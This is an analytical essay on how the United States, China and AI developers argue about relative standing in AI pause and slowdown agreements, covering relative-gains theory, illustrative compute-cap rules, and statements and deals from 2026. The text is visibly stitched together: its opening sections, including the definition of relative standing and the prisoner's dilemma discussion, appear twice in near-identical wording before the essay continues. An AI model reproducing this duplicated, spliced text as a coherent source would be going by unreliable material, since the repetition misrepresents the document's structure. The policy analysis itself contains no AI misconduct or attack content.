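# How states and developers argue about relative standing in AI pause and slowdown agreements

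## What relative standing means in a pause agreement

A party's relative standing is its position compared with its rivals, and an agreement to pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence affects it. A pause halts the development of more capable AI systems for a stated time or until some condition is met. A slowdown, which its advocates often call pacing, deliberately reduces the rate of development. Under either kind of agreement, the party that is ahead fears losing its lead, and the party that is behind fears being held in second place. The argument mostly concerns the United States, which leads in frontier AI capability, and China, which is behind.

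In November 2026, President Donald Trump voiced the leading country's fear of falling behind when he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails, but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On the follower's side, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn in *America First Meets Safety First* that if Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they may cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. This is an outside reading of Beijing's motives, but it suggests why it might be hard to get China to promise to stay second.

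### When relative gains block a deal

A party's absolute gain from an agreement is how much better off the agreement leaves it. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than its rival. A pause that lowered the risk of catastrophe would benefit both the leading country and its rival, but the leader would gain less than its rival if the rival used the pause to catch up.

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether states care more about absolute or relative gains. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) describes two camps. Neoliberal institutionalists assume that states look mainly to absolute gains and so expect a fair amount of cooperation, while structural realists suppose that states look largely to relative gains and expect conflict. Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988).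 No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, a condition the field calls anarchy, and a partner that gains more now may later be a stronger rival. Grieco argued that institutionalists had misunderstood how much anarchy reduces states' willingness to cooperate.

The prisoner's dilemma, which both camps used, helps show how this fear affects a bargain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, gives a numerical version. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5 when they could have lost 1.

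If each player also cares about the rival's result and subtracts half of it from its own, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by only 2 points instead of 4, and the reward for cheating a cooperative partner rises from 1 point to 5.5. If each player subtracts all of the rival's result, mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors. He argued that they matter much less when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on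 them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, again attacked the claim about the number of competitors, which he thought rested on two inaccurate assumptions. Much of this dispute may not matter for AI. Trump regards the contest for leadership as one between the United States and China alone, according to Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026), and Snidal and the realists agree that relative gains impede cooperation between two rivals.

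Powell's own contribution was to trace the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, and to treat it as changing with them. A student essay on the site E-IR explains plainly that relative gains dominate and the prospects for cooperation are bleak when states would lose little by fighting, but that states can look at absolute gains when the likely losses are large enough to deter them. This seems to me the most useful form of the theory for AI, because it shifts the question from what governments want to what a lead would let them do.

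## What relative standing means in a pause agreement

In any agreement to pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence, the party that is ahead fears losing its lead, and the party that is behind fears being kept in second place. A pause halts the development of more capable AI systems for a stated time or until some condition is met. In a slowdown, which its advocates often call pacing, development continues but is deliberately slowed. Either one affects the parties' relative standing, meaning each party's position compared with its rivals. The argument is mostly about the United States, which leads in frontier AI capability, and China, which is behind.

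In November 2026, President Donald Trump voiced the leader's fear of falling behind when he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On the follower's side, *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) warns that if Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they may cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. This is an outside reading of Beijing's motives, but it suggests why it might be hard to get China to promise to stay second.

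### When relative gains block a deal

A party's absolute gain from an agreement is how much better off the agreement leaves it. Its relative gain is its gain compared with its rival's. A pause that lowered the risk of a catastrophe would benefit both countries, but it would leave the leader relatively worse off if the follower used the time to catch up.

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether states care more about absolute or relative gains. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) describes two camps. Neoliberal institutionalists assume that states look mainly to absolute gains, and so stress the prospects for cooperation, while structural realists assume that states look largely to relative gains and stress the prospects for conflict. Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued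 that institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to enforce their promises, makes states less willing to cooperate. A partner that gains more from cooperation may later become a stronger rival.

The prisoner's dilemma, a game that both camps used, helps show how this fear affects a bargain. In the version given in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 10. Each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5 each instead of 1.

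If each player also cares about the rival's result and subtracts half of it from its own, mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection, but by 2 points instead of 4. The gain from cheating a cooperative partner rises from 1 point to 5.5. If each player subtracts all of the rival's result, mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors. He argued that they matter much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less again when there are more than two competitors. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal responded with a further proof that his result did not depend on them. Mosher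 (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, also disputed the claim that relative gains matter less with more competitors, which he thought rested on two inaccurate assumptions. Much of this dispute may not matter for AI. Trump regards the contest for leadership as one between the United States and China alone, according to Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026), and Snidal and the realists agree that relative gains impede cooperation between two rivals.

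Powell's own contribution was to trace the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, so that it rises and falls as those constraints change. According to a student essay on the site E-IR, relative gains dominate and the prospects for cooperation are bleak when states would lose little by fighting, but cooperation is feasible when they would lose enough to be deterred. Applied to AI, this means the concern depends on what a lead would let governments do, rather than simply on what they want. A lead that only brought in more software sales would be worth conceding for a safer world, but not one that let its holder disarm or coerce the other side with little loss to itself.

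Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that relative gains block a mutually useful deal only if the states cannot commit not to use an advantage from the deal to extract more later, and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. An AI pause plausibly meets the first condition. A country that came out of a pause further ahead could promise restraint, but its rival would have little means of enforcing the promise. The usual remedy is tit-for-tat, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates when it stops. It may fail here because the side that has lost ground may no longer be able to retaliate. The shift in power can matter even without war, because arms can also influence how states resolve disputed issues, as Fearon (2018) models in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*.

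States still have to bargain over how to divide the gains. Fearon points out that they must choose among many possible agreements before they can enforce any of them, and that the longer they expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to bargain hard over its terms. The side that is ahead may also prefer to wait. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this brought for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as a case for holding out until the other side backs down, even if that means an arms race.

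### Who is doing the restraining

A pause or slowdown may cover one developer, all the developers in one country, or rival states. People in this debate often respond to a proposal for one of these with an objection that applies to another.

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to competitors at home and abroad. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company was considering slowing work on its most advanced models and hoped competitors would do the same, according to RMF24's *AI doprowadzi do zagłady ludzkości?*.

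If all the developers in a country slow down together, they can keep their positions relative to one another, but the country may fall behind others. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, called for companies to slow the rate at which models become more capable. Coordination between competitors can break antitrust law, so Amodei and other executives asked the government for an exemption. David Sacks, the architect of the Trump administration's light-touch approach to AI, told them to go ahead and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*. Trump himself replied in terms of competition between countries, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as A News reported in *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). His objection applies to American companies slowing while Chinese ones do not,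 and it has much less force against an agreement that binds both.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model of the difference between unilateral and mutual restraint. A country that restrains itself alone is exposed to its rival's progress, whereas under mutual restraint neither loses ground to a rival that is still advancing. A mutual agreement can still impose unequal duties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a US company builds a system that can automate almost all remote work, at a time when the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments settle on a mostly one-directional deal in which China checks that American development is moving slowly. In return for accepting second place, China might get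 access to the previous generation of models or some of the economic benefits.

### Four rules that all look equal

Compute means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and developers measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses. An agreement can cap a country's compute or the FLOP used to train a single model. A country with few chips can still reach a high FLOP total by running them for longer.

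Suppose that the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 40. Negotiators could propose any of these rules and call it equal treatment:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | What is equal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Freeze at existing levels | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | Neither party may grow |
| Cut by half | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | Both give up the same percentage |
| Equal cut of 30 | 70 | 10 | 7 | Both give up the same amount |
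| Common ceiling of 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 | Both face the same limit |

Under the equal cut, the follower loses three quarters of its compute and the leader loses less than a third, so the rule is much worse for the follower than it sounds. Under the common ceiling, the leader gives up 60 units and the follower gives up nothing. The cut by half preserves the ratio between the parties, as the naval treaties between the world wars did. Both sides can still object to it, the leader because it scraps 50 units while the follower scraps 20, and the follower because it gives up its chance to catch up.

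A ratio also leaves out how much compute each party has. The freeze and the cut by half both leave the leader with 2.5 times as much compute as the follower. But if some decisive military capability required 60 units, the leader could build it under the freeze and neither party could build it under the cut. A follower might therefore accept the same ratio at a lower level of compute, and a leader might refuse it.

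The height of a ceiling also matters. A ceiling of 100 would initially leave the leader at 100 and the follower at 40, just as the freeze would, but the follower could then grow until it drew level. That would take about eight months if its compute doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes in an illustrative calibration.

### Which yardstick to use

The example assumes that everybody agrees on what to count, but real parties may not. Fearon notes that the main obstacles in SALT I, the US-Soviet arms talks that ended in 1972, included which missiles would count and what their relative levels would be. Parties to an AI agreement would have more measures to choose from: the best available model, the lag, compute, energy supply, adoption across the economy, and military use.

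The lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, usually measured in months. It is easy to misread, because a follower six months behind would not necessarily draw level six months after the leader stopped. Part of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader, and the follower has less left to learn as the gap closes. Gan therefore distinguishes the lag from the capability gap, which is the distance between the two countries' systems on some scale, and from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and stay ahead.

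Different measures can also give opposite answers about who is ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the United States with about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and with $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet describes the two countries' best models as converging. It attributes this partly to rising algorithmic efficiency, meaning that better methods get more capability from the same amount of compute. In some accounts, China has the advantage in energy. Arab 48 reports that Trump puts China about a year behind but says it does not face the same obstacles as the United States in building data centres and supplying them with electricity. Brundage and Werner think that Beijing could push towards a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than Washington could, if it came to see AI as a matter of regime survival.

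Anyone who uses an estimate of the present gap to argue about fairness therefore needs to say what it measures. A leader in compute has reason to prefer a rule that limits the best model but not its hardware, while a follower that can build power stations quickly has reason to resist any limit on data centres. Adoption and military use complicate the comparison further, because both could continue during a halt in training, and two armies with equally capable models might use them very differently.

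### What keeps growing during a pause

A pause in training does not stop chip factories or construction sites unless the agreement also covers them. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader starts a two-year pause with 100 units of compute and doubles it every year, while the follower starts with 40 and doubles it every six months. At the end of the pause, the leader has 400 units and the follower has 640. Neither has trained a better model or broken a rule, and the capability gap is unchanged, but the follower restarts with 1.6 times as much compute as the leader. If the growth rates were reversed, the leader would finish with 1,600 units, 10 times the follower's 160.

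Compute growth also makes cheating easier. If a country's compute doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years. A secret training run that would have occupied all of the country's chips at the start would then need only a sixteenth of them for the same length of time, and better algorithms would reduce that share further. A breakout is an advance, secret or open, beyond the agreed limits. Gan argues that compute growth steadily shortens the response window, the time a party has to act before a rival's breakout becomes decisive. A party weighing an agreement therefore has to consider how the agreement's value will change over the course of the pause, and whether limits on compute or research should tighten as it goes on.

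### What different kinds of evidence can show

Public statements show how a government or developer chooses to measure relative standing and what it wants others to believe. Its conduct is better evidence of what it would accept, particularly when restraint means losing money or position. The arms control record shows which unequal terms rivals have signed and what later caused those agreements to fail, although battleships and missile silos are far easier to count than training runs.

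Formal models can show that a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions and how much the conclusion shifts when the assumptions change, but the assumptions need support from other sources. Estimates of the gap between the United States and China provide some of that support, each for the measure it uses. Studies of verification, the means by which parties check that others keep to an agreement, narrow the choice of rules, since a ceiling that nobody can check offers little protection to a party that obeys it. Draft terms are useful because their drafters have to specify who counts the 100 and the 40, on what date, and what happens when the count is wrong.

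## What the American, Chinese and other governments say

By late November 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly offered to limit how capable its AI systems could become. American officials mostly argued that China would use a pause to overtake the United States. Chinese officials and state media mostly treated talk of a slowdown as a way to keep China behind.

### The American case against a pause

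Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, rejected a pause on 8 September 2026 at an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart News in Washington. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He added that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He had already called China's getting ahead the biggest AI risk in June, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

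Bessent argues that China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does, so an American pause would give China the lead, which he considers worse than the risks of continuing. Like Trump's reply to Amodei, this argument is weak if China pauses too. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that wants the two governments to discuss pacing, noticed this and concluded that Chinese cooperation could change Bessent's mind, but also that it might make no difference.

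To reject a joint pause as well, the administration must also argue that China would agree and then cheat. In Kelly and Feng (2026), *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, NPR's White House correspondent Emily Feng attributes this claim to Trump and his advisers, who think China might promise restraint, "flake out", and use the time to pull ahead. The officials' public remarks do not address whether verification could detect such cheating. Feng questioned an earlier step in the argument, whether China could build the most dangerous systems first or even wanted to. She said the United States still had a substantial lead in hardware and software, and Chinese planning documents emphasized applying AI quickly.

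House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument in September. He said there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Reuters reported his remarks, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times cited them in an article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished as *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Johnson's two points are in tension, because the country would lose the same edge if companies regulated themselves by slowing down.

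Bessent also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He told the House Financial Services Committee in September that "distillation" was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. On the day of his Breitbart appearance, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation since at least late 2024, potentially "with Chinese government awareness".

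If Bessent is right about distillation, his case against a pause is weaker. A developer that learns from a stronger model's outputs can come close to matching that model, but surpassing it is much harder. If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese companies would have nothing better to copy and would have to overtake them using their own research and chips. Bessent told the same committee that the United States had a substantial lead in advanced chips. China might still overtake the United States during a long enough pause, but that danger depends on the pause's length, and "we can't pause" rules out even a three-month pause.

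Trump's statements changed over the autumn. In September he said he was not worried about AI causing human extinction but was worried about losing the race, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κάνει... rebranding στην AI και δοκιμάζει τον όρο «Υπερνοημοσύνη»* reported that, days before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, Trump said he would not limit the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

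Trump sounded more flexible in the CBS interview about "a deep second position". He recorded it on the Friday after midterm elections in which his party lost both the House and the Senate, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* describes him as open to working with Democrats on safeguards. Taken literally, his condition allows a good deal of restraint. If the United States leads by a year, as he says, a slowdown that set it back six months would still leave it in first place. He has not drawn that conclusion in public.

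In the same interview, Trump said "China has no guardrails, by the way" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). This is wrong as a description of Chinese law. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian outlet, describes a centralised system with strict rules on content and algorithms. But such rules mostly restrict what a model may say, not how capable it may become, and Trump may have meant only that China doesn't limit capability. According to Arab 48, he also said that what Xi decides in China gets done. If so, Beijing could halt its developers faster than Washington could, but it is unclear whether it would choose to.

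On 19 November, Trump addressed Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen, at a meeting chaired by Xi. According to the Daily Jagran, he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." SI, short for super intelligence, is his preferred name for AI. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" which needed careful management. This went further than Bessent had in September. Bessent's objection would no longer apply if China joined a pause, whereas Trump rejected international limits without mentioning who else might accept them.

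Some in Washington disagree with the administration. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would suspend development of very advanced AI until the federal government had set safety rules. Știrile ProTV also mentions a bipartisan plan, the FRONTIER Act, to regulate how companies deploy advanced models. If China did nothing, the Sanders-Casar bill would amount to a unilateral pause, which the administration objects to.

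### Selling chips to the rival and withholding them

Export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or model access abroad, let a leading state affect relative standing without an agreement, by slowing the follower while continuing its own development. American policy on these controls has been much less consistent than American speeches about the AI race.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 model to approved customers in China. That morning, a US attorney in Texas had publicised an operation that intercepted $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, called the decision "a disaster" and compared it to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,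 argued that China's military would get the chips it needed anyway. Feng saw a "big tension" in wanting to beat China while selling it the hardware to compete.

The Commerce Department took steps on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that "the remote access has been curtailed" and that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

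Renting matters because Chinese companies can train models on chips outside China. If a pause limited each country's compute, negotiators would have to decide whether rented chips count toward the limit of the country where they are located or the country whose companies use them. Counting only by location would favor whichever side rented more abroad, since those chips would not count toward its limit.

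Some people want to use export controls to bring about an agreement. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues for this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks much tighter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. In his view, Beijing would then see American AI as a serious threat to its security and would accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States. In the meantime, he would keep talks going, but only on safety, with export controls off the agenda.

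This argument has some merit, since a country that expects to fall further behind has more reason to want a halt. But McGuire also says that an agreement would be impossible to verify at present and that China would be unlikely to honour it. He expects fear of detection and reprisal to make China comply once American models are far enough ahead, which assumes that better AI makes hidden training runs easier to find. It might, but it is not obvious that a better language model would help find a secret data centre. Pressure could also provoke the rash Chinese response that Brundage and Werner warned of.

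The administration has put some limits on its own companies. According to the Center for American Progress, it created a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models, applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so for a time Americans could get Chinese models more easily than some American ones. These measures delayed releases and left companies free to train better models, but they make it hard to argue that the administration thinks every restriction helps China.

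### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government has been less direct. When reporters asked about the American calls for a slowdown in September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI, according to a Global Times article that Sputnik republished. He said fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI. In the article's account of his reply, Guo did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

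The Global Times argued more bluntly that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were both trying to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the paper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants "everyone else to slow down". He doubted that any company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, said Americans assumed that others would treat them the way Americans would treat others.

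The paper had some evidence for its reading, since Amodei had coupled his call for pacing with a request for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The reading fits the US government less well. If Washington's main aim were containment, and a slowdown served it, one would expect Bessent and Johnson to support a slowdown that bound China. The Global Times explains this by attributing both positions to protectionism, but then almost any American policy would confirm its theory. The article shows how Chinese state media wanted readers to understand the American debate, but it is weaker evidence of what Xi would accept in private.

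Around the start of September, a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, gave a clearer indication of China's terms. According to the Center for American Progress's summary in translation, the post set two conditions for AI talks with the United States. The first was to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that Washington should prove its rules were "equally effective against its own companies" by investigating those companies and submitting them to outside audits. The think tank believes the United States had already mostly met the second condition, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law would require third-party audits of frontier models from January 2028. These are state measures, however, and Beijing may well want federal action.

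The first condition matters more for relative standing. It would let China accept limits on, say, models that help terrorists build weapons, while rejecting a general cap on capability as a disguised attempt to compete. But the same model can be both dangerous and a source of competitive advantage. A system that finds software flaws far better than any person is a commercial product, a military asset and a danger if it escapes control, and a cap would affect all three.

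Xi has spoken more warmly about coordination. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July at China's initiative, he said countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control". At a conference in Shanghai the same month, he called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation" and said it should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", as The Daily Jagran reported. Read together, the speeches support common safety rules and wider access for countries that are behind. Wider access would narrow the American lead, so the speeches don't support a freeze that would preserve it.

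Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, put it more aggressively at a meeting in Malaysia: "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Gao does not speak for the government, but his position follows easily from Xi's.

McGuire offers an American explanation of this. He writes that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet position and contributed to the country's decline. He expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI capabilities in the same way. He also says that the United States sent technical experts to the two governments' AI safety talks in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire helped run American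 policy at the time, so this is one side's account. The complaint is consistent with China's position, since a country that is behind and needs the leader's permission to buy chips has good reason to bring up export controls whenever the leader wants something.

### Why a freeze now could be a bad bargain for China

An opinion article in The Brussels Times (2026) sets out reasoning that Chinese officials have mostly left unsaid. China appears to be closing the gap with the United States in advanced models and is adding electricity generation much faster, so a slowdown now would limit its progress just as those advantages began to count. Meanwhile, building is getting harder in the United States. The article reports that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that roughly two-thirds of Americans now oppose building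 them.

The value of a freeze to China therefore depends less on today's gap than on the gap Beijing expects later. Suppose China is eight months behind and a freeze would keep it there for two years. If Beijing expected to be only four months behind by then without a freeze, the freeze would leave it four months further behind than it expected, but if it expected to be twenty months behind, the freeze would leave it twelve months closer. McGuire wants to move Beijing from the first expectation to the second, and his figure for tighter controls is about what that would take.

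The electricity argument is limited because data centres also need chips. McGuire estimated that in 2026 China would produce only about 2 per cent of the AI computing power of US firms, and Bessent described the Chinese chip industry as "probably many years behind". Until China can make or buy far more chips, spare power will do little to close the gap. A pause that covered only training would also leave China free to keep building. Its energy supply gives Beijing a reason to refuse a cap on compute or a very long freeze, but a much weaker reason to refuse a short halt in training.

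By the same reasoning, a front-runner whose lead is shrinking should want to freeze positions early. The Brussels Times article suggests that American companies have this motive, since a slowdown that bound China "would freeze the race while the American lead still exists". Yet the US government has not asked for a slowdown. It may expect its lead to last, or doubt that China would comply. It also has a large economic stake in continuing. Feng put investment in data centres at about $1 trillion in the current fiscal year and described AI as one of the things propping up the American economy.

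### What the two governments did agree

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Many of the outcomes concerned trade, including a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a truce that runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Progress on AI began shortly before the September summit. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 16 September that Bessent, just over a week after saying that the United States could not pause, said it was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. On 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super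 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

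After Shenzhen he announced a further agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The two countries had agreed in 2024 that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thought both governments would probably accept such a limit only for nuclear weapons, so the new agreement goes somewhat further than he expected. It does not define "major", and an army can still give AI a large part in planning, targeting and intelligence while a person approves the final order.

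A Chinese or American company could train a model ten times larger than its last one without breaching any of these measures. The channel would carry a warning after something had gone wrong, the dialogue requires the parties to talk, and the military rule covers how armed forces use existing systems. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

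Both governments may have been able to sign because none of the measures reduces the leader's lead or stops the follower from catching up, so they didn't have to agree on which of them was ahead. The measures could still help a later agreement. Governments that had compared testing methods would find it easier to define a dangerous capability, and an incident channel would give them a place to raise a suspected breach.

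### Governments outside the talks

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, endorsed the pacing of AI in her annual address on 16 September, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models. Neither had any visible effect on the Trump-Xi summit. The Brussels Times article describes Europe as a large economy far behind the United States and China in compute and frontier models, with no place in the negotiations even though its AI Act already provides for model evaluations, incident reports and capability thresholds. A European government that supports pacing gives up less than an American one would, because it has much less of a lead to lose. Its support may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of what the United States, as the leader, should accept.

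India prefers flexible rules suited to local needs over strict, uniform international ones, according to The Daily Jagran. It is one of the largest users of AI but has limited access to the most powerful models, and it is spending public money on its own computing capacity. A freeze at existing levels would keep India much further behind than China, in return for protection from risks it had done little to create.

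Other developing countries have a different interest, which is access to AI models. China offers them open-weight models and, through the BRICS group of emerging economies, has proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop releasing more capable models, these countries would lose access to the next generation without having had a say. They might reasonably ask for something in exchange, such as guaranteed use of existing models.

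The American export measures of November already affect data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese customers, so companies in the host countries may lose business because of a rule their governments did not write. A bilateral pause would probably need those governments' help too, because if it covered only data centres in the United States and China, a developer could try to move a training run elsewhere. Countries with spare power and chips would be the most likely to attract such runs, and they would have to accept inspections or turn away a valuable customer. The Center for American Progress expects Washington to consult its partners before considering any joint testing or regulation with Beijing, but does not say what those partners should get for agreeing.

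### How much the statements reveal

Officials choose their words for an audience. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, judged that Bessent's warnings of 8 September were aimed at Americans upset about data centres in their neighbourhoods. An official who wants people to accept the noise and higher electricity bills has reason to make the Chinese threat sound as large as possible. Trump expressed openness to guardrails days after the Democrats won Congress, while his refusal in Shenzhen came in front of foreign leaders, with Xi presiding. He may have meant both, since a president can accept domestic safeguards and still object to international ones.

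Bargaining distorts the statements further, because a government that might accept a pause still gains by sounding reluctant: the other side may offer more. Bessent's "won't pause" came shortly before planned talks with Chinese officials, and China Central Television published its conditions during the same few weeks. From public remarks alone, an outsider could not easily tell whether a government would refuse every limit or was holding out for better terms. A specific offer, with numbers and a method of checking, would help show which, because the other side could accept it and hold the government to it.

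The governments' actions provide a little more evidence of their views. The Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China, which is hard to explain if it really believed that nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead. Most likely, it also cares about export revenue and thought the United States could give up some of its lead. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built up its own chip industry. If he is right, Beijing has given up computing power it could have had immediately so that it will depend less on the United States later. In that case, it is probably planning for a long contest and would want to know what would happen to its chip supply before agreeing to a pause.

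## What AI developers say, and what they do

The leading American AI developers have gone further than either government in supporting a slowdown. By autumn 2026, the heads of several had said publicly that they wanted to slow down, usually on condition that their rivals did too.

### From the 2023 letter to a conditional offer

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Al Jazeera's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause, warns humans risk losing control* names Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, among the letter's backers. The usual objection was that companies conscientious enough to stop would lose ground to rivals that carried on. To address this, the institute asked for a verifiable pause that included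 every key developer, but the letter provided no way to check compliance, and no leading developer agreed to stop.

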